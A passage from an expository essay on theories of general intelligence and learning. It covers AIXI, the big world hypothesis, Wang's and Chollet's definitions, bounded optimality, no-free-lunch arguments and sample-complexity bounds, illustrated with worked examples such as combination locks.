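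AIXI would come to favour a short program that generates the whole pattern, and could then predict even the switches. It has room for every computable hypothesis, so it keeps learning only while it is uncertain which one is true. The small agent has to keep learning because it can't store what it has learned. *Reward is enough* had already departed from AIXI by assuming an agent with limited memory that must act in real time, since a lion keeps attacking while its prey thinks. It describes universal frameworks like Hutter's as theoretical but incomputable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that an agent smaller than its world may be unable to store even one valid hypothesis about it, which rules out AIXI's kind of Bayesian updating.

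The example also weakens the defence that an idealised model may leave out practical limits. The best small learner follows a different rule, rather than an approximation of the best unlimited learner's rule, and someone who studied only the unlimited case would have no reason to look for the small learner's rule.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalise the big world hypothesis in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. Their environment is a universal computer, such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that can simulate any program. The agent is a program running in a finite part of this environment, so the environment has more capacity than the agent, however large the agent grows. They replace reward with interactivity, which is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. In practice,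 they measure it by how much better an agent predicts when it keeps learning than when it stops.

In this setting an agent that stops learning is always suboptimal. This is partly because of the chosen objective, since agents score higher on interactivity if they continue to learn, and the result does not necessarily hold for an agent that maximises food or pebbles. The accompanying experiment is more troubling for anyone hoping to build an agent that keeps learning. Deep nonlinear networks, the standard kind, struggled to sustain interactivity, while simpler linear networks sustained more of it as their size increased. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also criticises the theory, arguing that four standard foundations of the field work against continual learning.

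The hypothesis also leads Sutton and Javed to reject training on synthetic data, which Sutton calls "a big mistake", because any simulator that people write is tiny compared with the world. When their interviewer brought up self-driving cars, many of which learned mainly in simulation, Javed answered that engineers had to keep correcting the simulator by hand. He wants agents to build and correct their own simulators. AlphaZero and the Atari agents are awkward cases for this view, because they learned in small, fixed worlds of this kind. Silver and Sutton admit that agents of that generation did not progress from simulation to reality.

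### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver left DeepMind and in January 2026 became a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a London company incorporated two months earlier, according to company records found by Fortune (2026). In April the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion. Cooley, the law firm that advised the company, says in *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026) that the company's mission is to create a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience. The announcement contains no technical results. Investors include Nvidia, Google and the British Business Bank, according to UKTN (2026). Their investment is evidence that they believe in Silver and his approach, but not evidence of how much experience a superlearner would need.

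Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab in Toronto. They aim to build an agent with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, the power a human brain uses according to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*. Sutton had outlined a design in a 2025 talk, which Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) summarises. In this design, every component learns continually, and the system keeps forming new abstractions. It also learns a separate step size for every weight, so each part of the model can adapt at its own speed.

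Sutton told Sequoia's interviewers that nothing is wrong with prior knowledge in principle, and that engineers will probably copy a trained robot and let the copy keep learning. He objects to researchers who build in human knowledge at the expense of learning. He also seems less confident about existing methods than he was in the 2025 essay, where he and Silver wrote that current technology, with the right algorithms, was already a strong enough foundation. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*, he called current deep learning "weak and inefficient" at the lab's launch and said that it needed fundamentally new ideas.

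## The view that intelligence depends on prior knowledge and limited resources

Sutton and Javed treat an agent's small size as a reason for it to keep learning. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, goes further in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), defining intelligence as the capacity to adapt with "insufficient knowledge and resources". This definition excludes any agent with unlimited computing power, such as AIXI. Other critics object that AIXI starts without prior knowledge, and argue that people and animals learn quickly because they begin with a great deal of it. Wang does not share that objection, and the two objections need separate answers.

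### Wang's definition

Programmers usually solve a problem by stating which output belongs to each input, finding an algorithm that produces it, and running the algorithm on every case. This fails if nobody can state the problem exactly, if nobody knows an algorithm, or if the algorithm takes too long. People constantly face such problems and still cope with them. Wang thinks intelligence is this ability to cope, and that a definition that also covered ordinary software would add nothing to the idea of computation.

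He defines a shortage by three conditions. The system has roughly constant speed and memory, so it must manage how it uses them. It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and a correct answer may be worthless if it is late. It is also open to tasks of any content, including ones that exceed its skills or contradict its beliefs.

In this setting, adapting means using past experience to predict the future and dividing limited resources among unlimited demands. Wang counts the attempt as adaptation whether or not it succeeds, so a farmer who plants according to the last ten years of rainfall is adapting even if a drought then ruins the crop. The opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, called instinct in animals and computation in machines. A fixed ability is usually simpler and more efficient when nothing changes, and neither works when everything changes unpredictably,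 so intelligence has the advantage only between these extremes.

*Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply to Wang, suggests giving task success a slightly larger role, in line with how people talk about animals and human experts. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) keeps the limits on energy, time and memory, but counts internal structure toward intelligence only if it helps a system predict, act or recover from disturbance. This seems an improvement, because Wang himself ranks systems partly by how efficiently they adapt, which is hard to judge without looking at results.

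AIXI meets half of Wang's condition, because it starts with too little knowledge but has unlimited time and memory. Wang says that AIXI basically checks every possibility and picks the best, which people do not usually regard as an intelligent way to solve a problem. He also objects that AIXI's actions can change its rewards but not its environment. That objection is misleading, because in Hutter's framework the environment's responses can depend on the whole history, including the agent's past actions. If an agent burns down a house, it will find the house gone, even though the program that simulates the house stays the same.

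Wang admires the exactness and simplicity of the Legg–Hutter definition and does not call it wrong, but he says it addresses a different problem from his. His own system, NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), divides its processing time among many tasks according to their priority. If the same task comes up twice, NARS may take a different path and reach a different answer, because its beliefs have changed in the meantime. Its rules of inference are built in, but it acquires most of its knowledge of particular subjects from experience, so it starts with nearly as little of that knowledge as AIXI.

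### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, also want a theory of intelligence that accounts for the resources that thinking uses, but they keep the idea of a best possible agent. They distinguish four standards of rationality.

| Standard | What the agent does | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Takes the action with the highest expected value at every instant | Choosing takes time, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments |
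| Calculative rationality | Eventually finds the action that was best when it began to think | A chess program may take 10^50 times too long |
| Metalevel rationality | Finds the best combination of thinking and acting for each decision | Deciding what to think about also takes time |
| Bounded optimality | Runs the best program that its machine can run | The designer has to find that program |

AIXI is perfectly rational relative to its prior. Bounded optimality drops the search for the best action and looks for the best program. For a machine M and an environment ν,

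best program = the p that maximises V(π_p, ν), among all programs p that M can run

where π_p is the policy that results when M runs p, including any delay while it thinks.

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the idea with an automated mail-sorting facility. Suppose each parcel reaches the sorting gate one second after a camera photographs it (an invented figure), and a late decision counts as an error.

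| Program | Time on the slow machine | Correct if in time | Score on the slow machine | Score on one twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 s | 99% | 0% | 99% |
| B | 0.8 s | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| C | 0.2 s | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A perfectly rational agent would sort every parcel as well as the evidence allows, without delay. Program A's answers are closest to that ideal, but it is the worst choice for the slow machine, where B is bounded-optimal.

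Limits can also change which behaviour is best. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If they play a fixed number of rounds, players with unlimited reasoning power work backwards from the last round and defect in every round. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman about players that are simple machines with a limited number of internal states. An essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if that number is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

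They also suspect, without proof, that simple designs that find the right action given enough time are poor starting points for agents with little time. If they are right, scaling down AIXI may be a bad way to design a practical agent.

Wang thinks this work still assumes too much. NARS can't pick the best from a given set of programs, because it has to assemble each solution from smaller steps under varying time pressure. Its problem-solving processes do not repeat exactly, so the usual theory of algorithm running time does not apply to them. In the mail-sorter example, Program B may never learn anything, yet Russell and Subramanian would still call it optimal for its machine, whereas Wang would call it computation. He similarly objects to Herbert Simon's older notion of bounded rationality, because a limited system could satisfy it by accepting only tasks it can handle.

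One can prove that a program is boundedly optimal, which is an advantage over Wang's definition. But the proof requires the designer to specify the environment, and Wang is concerned only with systems whose designers could not do this.

### Skill relative to a starting point

Experience is a limited resource too. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, relative to its priors, its experience and how difficult it is to generalise. By "priors" he means everything a system has before it starts, not just prior probabilities. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses the definition as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure required.

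Chollet argues that a system given unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited practice can perform very well at any number of tasks while hardly being able to generalise at all. A measure of intelligence must therefore control for both knowledge and practice. He also argues that intelligence always relates to some range of tasks. He concludes that researchers should compare a general AI with people and give it similar knowledge to start from.

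The Legg–Hutter measure already penalises slow learning, because an agent loses reward while it learns, but it does not penalise built-in knowledge. If a programmer writes expert chess knowledge into an agent, the agent's score rises a little, whereas on Chollet's view the credit belongs to the programmer. It's unclear where AIXI would fall on Chollet's scale. It has very little built-in knowledge, which counts in its favour, but nobody has shown that it would need only a feasible amount of experience.

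*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, doubts that everything we call intelligence reduces to this kind of efficiency, but accepts that efficiency is one manifestation of it. Chollet and Wang both connect intelligence with adapting to the unforeseen, though *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) warns that they may not mean the same thing by "adapt". Chollet measures the skill that a system gains, while Wang asks whether the system adjusts sensibly to its past experience, regardless of the results.

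### Infants and genomes

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake and colleagues (2016) describe two kinds of prior knowledge, or "start-up software", that appear early in human development. One is intuitive physics. Infants have simple concepts of objects, which let them follow an object over time and discount physically impossible paths. The other is intuitive psychology, the understanding that other people have goals and beliefs.

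Lake and colleagues argue that this knowledge speeds up learning because it carries over to new tasks, where the physics is the same. Suppose 1,024 rules could explain how the objects in a new game move, and only 32 of them are physically plausible. If each yes-or-no observation rules out half of the remaining rules, a learner that considers all 1,024 needs ten observations to find the right one, while a learner that begins with the 32 plausible rules needs five.

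The argument shows that such knowledge is useful and that infants have it early, but it doesn't by itself show that they are born with it, since infants have months of experience before most of these abilities appear. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, makes the stronger claim that most animal behaviour is encoded in the genome rather than produced by clever learning. Young animals don't need the enormous numbers of labelled examples that artificial neural networks do, and many people infer that animals learn mainly from unlabelled data. Zador's explanation is that animals are born with highly structured connections in the brain, which allow them to learn very rapidly. He thinks the wiring diagram is far too complex for the genome to list every connection, so the genome has to contain something more compact, such as rules for growing them.

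Stallard, writing for Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, where Zador works, describes this innate circuitry as far less general than the learning machines most AI researchers want to build. It prepares an animal for one way of life, such as living in trees.

Zador's argument is a good reason to doubt comparisons between an animal's first weeks and an artificial agent that starts from nothing. The animal's ancestors were selected over a very long time, and an agent without that history may have to make up for it with its own experience. But the argument concerns how much experience learning takes and leaves open whether AIXI is a good model of intelligence. Wang restricts the word "intelligence" to changes that a system makes within its lifetime in response to its own experience, so his definition excludes the genome's contribution and makes the behaviour that Zador emphasises mostly instinct.

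### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorems offer a more abstract argument for built-in knowledge, one that needs no evidence from biology. They show that every learning algorithm performs equally well when averaged uniformly over all possible problems of a certain type. In *The Foundations of Deep Learning with a Path Towards General Intelligence*, Özkural (2018) considers this a tacit premise of deep learning. Researchers conclude that no general method will work everywhere, so they build insights about images or language into their networks. Özkural likens this practice to innateness in people, and adds that the premise is open to dispute.

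The theorem is easy to check in a small case. An unknown function labels each of four objects 0 or 1, and a learner has seen that the first two labels are 1. Four functions fit these observations.

| Labels of the four objects | Errors if it guesses 1, 1 | Errors if it guesses 0, 0 | Uniform probability | Simplicity-weighted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
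| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

With uniform probabilities, guessing 1, 1 leads to one error on average, and so does every other guess. In general, with m possible labels, any algorithm mislabels an average of (m − 1)/m of the objects it has not seen. That is half for two labels and nine tenths for ten, the same as random guessing.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, reply that the uniform prior causes this result. It makes the labels independent, so examples carry no information about new cases. Under that prior, someone who had seen a blue sky for 1,000 years would have to think a green one just as likely tomorrow. They replace it with a version of Solomonoff's prior, which gives simple functions more weight. The last column of the table also gives simple functions more weight, assuming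 that the four functions have programs of 2, 3, 4 and 4 bits. Guessing 1, 1 now leads to 0.75 errors on average and guessing 0, 0 leads to 1.25, so some guesses are better than others.

Lattimore and Hutter's general proof uses the same idea. The learner knows all but a fixed number of the labels, and if all the known labels are 1, it guesses 1 for the rest. As the number of objects grows, the function that always gives 1 keeps at least a fixed share of the prior, while the weight of each rival that fits the known labels shrinks towards zero. The learner therefore beats chance in this case, and it can at least match chance in all others. Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak" because it guarantees only some advantage over chance.

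Lattimore and Hutter get a more useful bound for an incomputable learner that picks the simplest function consistent with its examples. If the examples are a small random share θ of n objects, and the true function has complexity K, the share of errors is at most roughly 2K/(nθ). For a 100-bit function, a million objects and labels for 1% of them, the bound is 2%. It also contains constants that depend on the reference machine, which they estimate at about 100 to 500 bits each. These could raise the bound to around 10% in this example.

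A critic can answer that the reply assumes the prior in dispute. Suppose that on another reference machine the function 1, 1, 0, 0 has the shortest program, and 1, 1, 1, 1 has the 3-bit one. Guessing 0, 0 is then the better choice, even though the data have not changed. Lattimore and Hutter concede that simplicity is still a bias, but call it universal because it favours no style of structured problem over another. They expect the choice of machine to matter little once there are more than about 1,000 objects, provided that the machine is "natural". The critic can still object that someone has to decide which machines are natural. Wang prefers simple concepts for a different reason, that they are easier to use, which does not imply that the world is simple.

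The no-free-lunch theorem does not show that a general-purpose learner is impossible, because it relies on a uniform prior, which is as much an assumption as the simplicity prior and far less believable. Even under a simplicity prior, however, such a learner might be slow to pick up the regularities of our world.

The reply also deals with an easier problem than the one AIXI faces. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of labeling each of the sixteen 4-bit strings, from 0000 to 1111, with its first bit. A learner that sees only the first eight labels sees only zeros, so it will probably conclude that every label is 0 and get the other eight wrong. Choosing the examples by coin flips prevents this, but an agent that learns by acting has no such guarantee, because its own actions determine what it sees. Lattimore and Hutter restrict their results to classification partly for this reason.

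### Replies on behalf of AIXI

Defenders of AIXI can accept nearly everything that Lake and Zador say about starting knowledge, because the theory can include such knowledge. Lattimore and Hutter measure the complexity of a set of labels when the machine can read a description of the objects on a separate tape. If each label is the last bit of an irregular object, the labels alone may look random, but a very short program can copy them from the tape. A designer could put an infant's knowledge of physics on such a tape, or choose a reference machine that has it built in.

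Putting a description of physics on the tape can change the prior enormously. Suppose physics takes 10,000 bits to describe, a particular room takes another 200, and an unphysical rival environment takes 1,000 with or without the tape. The rival has 2^9,200 times the weight of the room when the tape is blank, but the room has 2^800 times the weight of the rival once physics is on the tape.

The designer could also supply the knowledge as early experience, such as a long record of ordinary life given to AIXI before its first decision. AIXI would then use Bayes' rule to shift weight towards environments that fit the record. This needs no special reference machine, but someone has to collect the record, and if it contains other people's actions, the agent may not learn from it what its own actions do.

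Both methods can be used to defend AIXI as a model of intelligence, but they drop the assumption that the agent starts with no knowledge. An agent that starts with physics on its tape has not learned physics from scratch, and Chollet would give it less credit for skills that rely on that knowledge.

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) rejected adding limits on computational resources to their definition of intelligence, calling such limits "either superfluous, or wrong". They wrote that people do not normally judge intelligence relative to the resources it uses. Wang quotes this passage and replies that every intelligence test he knows of has a stated or implied time limit.

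The better defence is that a bound need not resemble what it bounds, which is the point of the comparison with thermodynamics. The Legg–Hutter measure also applies to any policy, including one that a slow machine produces. One could therefore replace ν with the mixture ξ in the definition of bounded optimality and ask which program for a given machine has the highest Legg–Hutter score. If the machine can run only finitely many programs, at least one must have the highest score, and AIXI will score at least as high. The Legg–Hutter measure and bounded optimality are therefore compatible, although nobody could compute the scores.

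That answers Russell and Subramanian well, but Wang less so. Wang explains attention and forgetting in NARS by its need to choose which tasks and beliefs to spend its limited time on. AIXI never has to make that choice, so even if it sets a valid upper limit, it can't explain why an intelligent system would attend to some things and forget others.

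## How much experience a universal agent needs

Lake, Zador and Chollet all give reasons to think that a learner without prior knowledge would need a great deal of experience, but they do not calculate how much. Mathematicians have proved limits on how much experience some kinds of learning need. Learning to predict takes little experience, but learning to act can take anywhere from a couple of attempts to more than would fit in the age of the universe. The number depends mostly on what the agent finds out when it is wrong.

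### Errors in prediction

Suppose a program K bits long generates a sequence, and a predictor guesses the sequence one bit at a time, seeing the correct bit after each guess. The predictor gives every program a weight of 2^(−length), as in Solomonoff's prior, and guesses the bit predicted by the programs with more total weight. Each error rules out the programs that predicted the wrong bit, and these held at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1, so after m errors it is at most 2^(−m). The true program is never ruled out, so the total is always at least 2^(−K), and m is therefore at most K. If the true program is 40 bits long, the predictor makes at most 40 errors, although there may be hundreds of billions of programs of that length.

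Hutter gives a more general bound that also covers sequences with an element of chance. Let L be the number of errors that a predictor would make if it knew the true probabilities. The universal predictor makes at most this many more:

2 ln 2 · K + 2 √(L · ln 2 · K)

If the sequence involves no chance, L is zero and the bound is about 1.39K. For a noisy sequence with K = 100, a predictor that knew the probabilities might make 1,000 errors, and the universal predictor would then make up to 665 more. By the time the informed predictor has made 100,000 errors, the excess is at most about 5,400, or 5%, so starting without knowledge eventually adds few errors compared with those that nobody could avoid.

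These numbers are feasible even for very complex sequences. A one-megabyte program has 8 million bits, so a universal predictor would make at most about 11 million errors when predicting the program's output. At one prediction a second, that many errors would take 128 days if every prediction were wrong. Nobody knows the length of the shortest program that predicts what a person sees, but if it were ten megabytes, the errors would still take less than four years.

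The bound limits the number of errors but not when they happen. A very short program can print a billion zeros and then switch to ones. A predictor that has seen those zeros will almost certainly get the next bit wrong, and no amount of earlier experience would have helped.

### One right action among many

An agent that acts often learns only that it did badly, whereas a predictor always learns what it should have guessed. Hutter shows how many errors this can cause with a class of environments in which one of N possible actions earns a reward of 1 and all the others earn 0. The right action has no description shorter than itself, so the environment's complexity K is about log₂ N. The agent can only try one action after another, and whatever order it chooses, the right action comes last in one of these environments. In that environment the agent makes N − 1 errors, or about 2^K.

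He concludes that K alone gives no useful limit on an agent's errors. He does not count this against AIXI, because every agent with no advance information about which action is right fails in the example.

For example, an agent might have to open a combination lock whose code is K random bits, entering a complete code at each try. If the lock only opens or stays shut, the agent needs about 2^K/2 tries on average. Other locks could have the same code but respond differently to a wrong try.

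| What the agent learns from a wrong code | Average tries, 20 bits | Average tries, 40 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the lock stayed shut | 524,000 | 550 billion |
| The position of the first wrong bit | 11 | 21 |
| Which bits are right and which are wrong | 2 | 2 |

At one try a second, opening the silent 20-bit lock takes six days on average, and the silent 40-bit lock about 17,400 years. If the lock shows the first wrong bit, each failure reveals one bit of the code, so the agent never needs more than 41 tries for 40 bits. In every row, the complexity of the code is the same and only the feedback changes.

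A reward that comes half the time carries one bit of information per step, while one that comes once in a thousand steps carries about 0.011 bits. The first try at the silent 40-bit lock yields about 0.00000000004 of the 40 bits the agent needs. Hutter advises anyone teaching an agent a complex game to call roughly the better half of its moves good and the rest bad, and to raise the standard as the agent improves, so that each verdict keeps carrying as much information as possible.

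Feedback also explains why the weak bound for AIXI as a sequence predictor, described earlier, may be too pessimistic. Its proof assumes only that each error eliminates at least one program, as each failure at the silent lock eliminates one code. But when the agent guesses a single bit, a wrong guess reveals the right bit. Hutter could not construct a sequence on which AIXI would make more errors than a multiple of K.

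An agent can open the silent lock only by guessing its code. Hutter's agent has a lifetime of about four billion steps, which is long enough to try every 32-bit code. Each further bit halves its chance of opening the lock, so its chance with a 40-bit code is one in 256.

### Choosing among a finite list of environments

Locks involve no chance or planning, but Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, proved limits for environments of every kind, provided that the agent knows the true one is on a list of N. They measure experience by sample complexity, which counts the steps on which the agent's policy is not ε-optimal. A policy is ε-optimal at a given step if its expected future reward from there is within ε of the best possible. An agent has sample complexity Λ if, whichever environment on the list is the true one, the probability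 of more than Λ such failures is less than a chosen δ.

Future reward here is the discounted sum of rewards, without the factor 1 − γ that Kim and Lee use to keep it below 1. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the sum can reach 100, so ε = 1 means coming within 1% of the maximum.

Their algorithm, Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning (MERL), repeats the following procedure:

1. It looks for the greatest disagreement left on the list: two environments, and a policy for which one predicts a much higher return than the other over the next d steps. It considers only policies that are optimal for some environment still on the list. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, d is 668 steps.
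2. If the two predictions differ by more than ε/4, MERL explores. It follows that policy for d steps and records the reward it actually collects.
3. If no disagreement is that large, MERL exploits. For one step, it does what would be best in the first environment on the list. The choice hardly matters, since all the remaining environments predict nearly the same rewards.
4. It removes an environment once the environment's predictions have missed by more, in total, than bad luck would plausibly explain.

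Suppose one environment predicts a return of 60 from some policy and another predicts 40. MERL tries the policy repeatedly, and the returns average about 40. The first environment's errors add up and MERL removes it, while the second's roughly cancel out. Even if the true value lies between the two predictions, at least one of them must be noticeably wrong, so every exploration provides evidence against at least one of the environments.

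Earlier algorithms for simpler environments count how often each action leads from one state to another. MERL cannot do this because no history occurs twice, so it compares predicted returns with actual returns instead.

Leaving out logarithmic factors, the sample complexity of MERL is at most of the order

N / (ε² · (1 − γ)³)

This formula combines the number of trials per environment, the length of each trial and the number of environments. Returns range from 0 to 1/(1 − γ), so a gap of ε is a fraction ε(1 − γ) of the range. The number of trials needed to detect a small difference in noisy results grows with the inverse square of the difference. For example, it takes about 10,000 flips to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 51% of the time. That gives 1/(ε²(1 − γ)²) trials. Each trial lasts about 1/(1 − γ) steps, because the agent has to wait for the rewards, and there are N environments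 to test.

For ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, the formula gives a million steps per environment. A list of 1,000 environments then takes a billion steps, or 32 years at one step a second. The constants in the proof are much larger, so these figures are a better guide to how the number of steps grows than to how long a real run would take.

The bound's dependence on N raises the same problem as the lock. A list of all the environments with programs of about K bits can have up to roughly 2^K entries, so each additional bit can double the bound. With 2^40 environments, the formula gives about 10^18 steps, or 35 billion years at one step a second, which is more than twice the age of the universe.

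A cleverer algorithm could not do much better on every list. Lattimore and colleagues describe N environments with the same four states and the same N actions. In environment number k, action k gives a slightly better chance of high reward than the others, which are all equally good. Trying one action reveals nothing about the rest, so this is a row of N slot machines with one that pays a little more. From known results about slot machines, they derive a lower bound for every possible algorithm:

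N / (ε² · (1 − γ)³) · log(1/δ)

The two bounds agree except for logarithmic factors, so MERL is close to the best possible algorithm for an agent that knows only that the true environment is on an arbitrary list.

The lower bound also applies to AIXI, but the upper bound does not. MERL explores until its remaining environments agree, whereas AIXI explores only when it expects this to increase its reward, and may stop too soon. MERL also treats every environment on its list alike, while AIXI favours the simple ones. If the true environment is simple, AIXI could therefore need much less experience, though the theorem does not quantify the difference.

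Like the bound for prediction, sample complexity limits the number of bad steps but not when they occur. It also compares each step with the best the agent could still do from that point, so an agent caught in a trap counts as near-optimal from then on. Lattimore and colleagues consider this a flaw in the measure.

### Infinite classes of environments

Most interesting classes contain infinitely many environments, but some are manageable because many of their members are nearly the same. Lattimore and colleagues define the distance between two environments as the largest difference in any policy's value between them, after any history. If N balls of radius ε cover the class, a modified MERL can treat each ball as a single environment. The bound stays the same except that it guarantees an accuracy of 2ε. Every class that is compact, in the mathematical sense, has such a finite cover.

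A slot machine that pays 1 with an unknown probability between 0 and 1 could be any of infinitely many machines. But with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, two machines whose probabilities differ by 0.01 differ in value by at most 1, so 50 balls of radius ε = 1 cover them all.

The cover grows quickly when there is more to learn. Ten independent slot machines require 50^10 balls, about 10^17, and MERL's bound grows accordingly. Yet an agent that played each machine 10,000 times would know every probability to within about 0.01 after 100,000 plays. The general bound is far too high here because it doesn't account for how one play eliminates, all at once, the huge number of balls that give the wrong probability for that machine.

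The class of all computable environments, which AIXI considers, has no finite cover. Lattimore and colleagues state that no algorithm has a finite sample complexity that holds for every environment in the class.

A variant of the two-action example from the first section shows why. Action A always gives a reward of 0.5. In one environment, action B never gives any reward. In each of the others, B gives no reward before some step T and a reward of 1 at every step from T on. All of these environments have short programs because they only need to store T.

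Suppose that, in the environment where B never gives a reward, an agent stops trying B at some point, say after step 10,000. It would also stop in the environment where B starts to give a reward at step 10,001, since the two are identical until then, and there it would take the worse action forever. If the agent instead never stops trying B, it wastes steps forever in the environment where B never gives a reward. Every agent therefore makes infinitely many mistakes in at least one of these environments.

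A finite lifetime would leave the agent with a finite number of environments to tell apart, but this would not help much in practice, because the number that could behave differently within four billion steps is still enormous.

### Visible and hidden states

These lower bounds all describe the worst environments in a class, and the ten slot machines show how misleading that can be. The best-studied case of helpful structure is the finite Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent always sees which of a finite number of states it is in, and the next state and reward depend only on that state and the agent's action. Covering the class of MDPs with balls gives a bound that is exponential in the number of states. Lattimore and colleagues point out that the true dependence is at most quadratic, because what the agent learns about one state rules out a large part of the class. For 1,000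 states, quadratic growth gives a factor of a million, while doubling with each state gives a factor of 2^1000.

The lock becomes an MDP if the agent enters one bit at a time and a display shows how many correct bits it has entered so far, returning to zero after a mistake. The number on the display is the state, so a 40-bit lock has 41 states, from 0 to 40. The agent learns at least one new bit from every mistake.

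If someone covers the display and lets the agent enter all 40 bits before the lock reacts, the mechanism inside doesn't have to be more complicated, but the agent faces the silent lock again. The environment is now a *partially observable* MDP, in which the agent must act without seeing the state. Lattimore and colleagues cite bounds for this class by Eyal Even-Dar, Sham Kakade and Yishay Mansour that are exponential and essentially impossible to improve.

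The quadratic bound for MDPs is of limited help in real environments, where most of the state is hidden from the agent. A cook can't see the temperature inside a loaf, and a chess player can't see the opponent's plans. The history contains clues to what is hidden, but if the agent treats the whole history as the state, states no longer repeat, so the bound is useless.

The number of states is a second difficulty. A room with 40 light switches has 2^40 possible settings, so even a bound that is quadratic in the number of states is too large to be useful. People notice that each switch controls a lamp, so they can solve 40 small problems instead of learning about every setting separately. In a *factored* MDP, the state is likewise made up of several variables, each of which depends on only a few others. Lattimore and colleagues report that bounds are known for this class as well, including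 for an agent that has to discover which variables depend on which.

Real skills probably contain parts of each kind. Suppose a chemist has to choose one of ten procedures at each of ten stages of a synthesis, and only one sequence produces the drug. If she can test only the final product, there are 10^10 sequences to try, which would take about 14 million years on average at one a day. If she can also test whether each intermediate substance is right, she needs at most 100 experiments. Chemists have instruments for these tests, but much of their skill lies in knowing what to measure, which an agent that started from nothing would also have to discover.

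Hutter recognised in 2003 that useful bounds would have to depend on more than K, and proposed properties that might make an environment easier. In a *passive* environment, the agent's actions have no effect on what happens next, as in weather forecasting. In a *factorizable* one, the agent's experience consists of separate episodes, such as a series of chess games. In a *forgetful* one, early events eventually stop mattering. He expected good bounds for repeated games in particular, but did not prove any, explaining that playing games is nearly as complex a problem as AI in general.

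### Learning in stages

A bound that is too large to be useful early in an agent's life may become useful later. Hutter's argument for this uses conditional complexity, the length of the shortest program for the environment when the program can read the agent's history. Suppose the environment takes 1,000 bits to describe, but the history already contains all but ten of them in some form. A bound of 2^K then shrinks from 2^1000 to about 2^10 for the rest of the agent's life, apart from constant factors. The agent may have picked up the other 990 bits just by watching, because learning to predict takes relatively little experience.

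In the earlier supervised-learning example, the agent learns the rule this way from labelled examples. Each example can carry many bits, so the agent can learn the rule in far fewer steps than the rule has bits.

Teachers can also divide a skill into stages. Solomonoff worked for many years on what he called training sequences, series of increasingly difficult problems in which the solutions to early problems are building blocks for later ones. Hutter suggests teaching chess in a similar way, starting with simpler games that contain some aspects of chess.

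Intermediate rewards can greatly reduce the number of tries an agent needs. If a 40-bit lock gives a reward after each correct group of ten bits, the agent finds each group in about 512 tries on average and opens the lock in about 2,050. At one try a second, that takes 34 minutes instead of 17,400 years.

But the saving requires stages that each help with the next, and a teacher who knows what they are. If the lock responds only to the complete code, having three correct groups of bits does not help the agent find the fourth. By choosing and ordering the tasks, the teacher also gives the agent information about the skill, so the agent does not learn it entirely from scratch.

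A natural environment can provide stages without a teacher. For example, a child learning to walk benefits from standing before taking a first step. Many everyday skills are plausibly like this, but the theorems do not establish how many, or whether an agent without prior knowledge would recognise the stages.

### The dispute over the falling apple

If an agent can learn most of what it needs by watching, the amount of experience it needs depends largely on how much an ideal reasoner could infer from a few observations. In his 2008 story "That Alien Message", Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, claimed that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, perhaps not as its favourite theory but as "a hypothesis under direct consideration". *SEQ RERUN: That Alien Message*, a later summary,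 makes the more modest claim that a large team of physicists and cryptographers could work out something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames.

The case for the strong claim begins with the amount of data. Each new bit can, on average, eliminate at most half of the remaining weight on the hypotheses, so 1,000 bits could in principle single out one hypothesis among 2^1000. An uncompressed colour image of a million pixels has 24 million bits. Most are redundant, but even a small fraction of them would exceed the number needed to write down the basic equations of physics. By this standard, human scientists use almost none of the information in their data.

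In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, the blogger titotal disputed the claim, objecting that the frames contain the wrong information. Infinitely many laws of physics are compatible with three pictures of an apple, and the simplest is constant acceleration. The evidence that distinguished Einstein's theory from Newton's came from other observations, including a slow shift in Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight near the Sun.

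A rough calculation supports him. If an apple falls one metre, the Earth's pull on it increases by about three parts in ten million. This changes its position by less than a thousandth of a millimetre, and the corrections from general relativity are hundreds of times smaller. If each pixel covers a millimetre, constant acceleration, Newton's law and Einstein's theory all predict the same pictures. The ratio between their weights therefore stays exactly what it was in the prior, even after the agent has seen three million frames.

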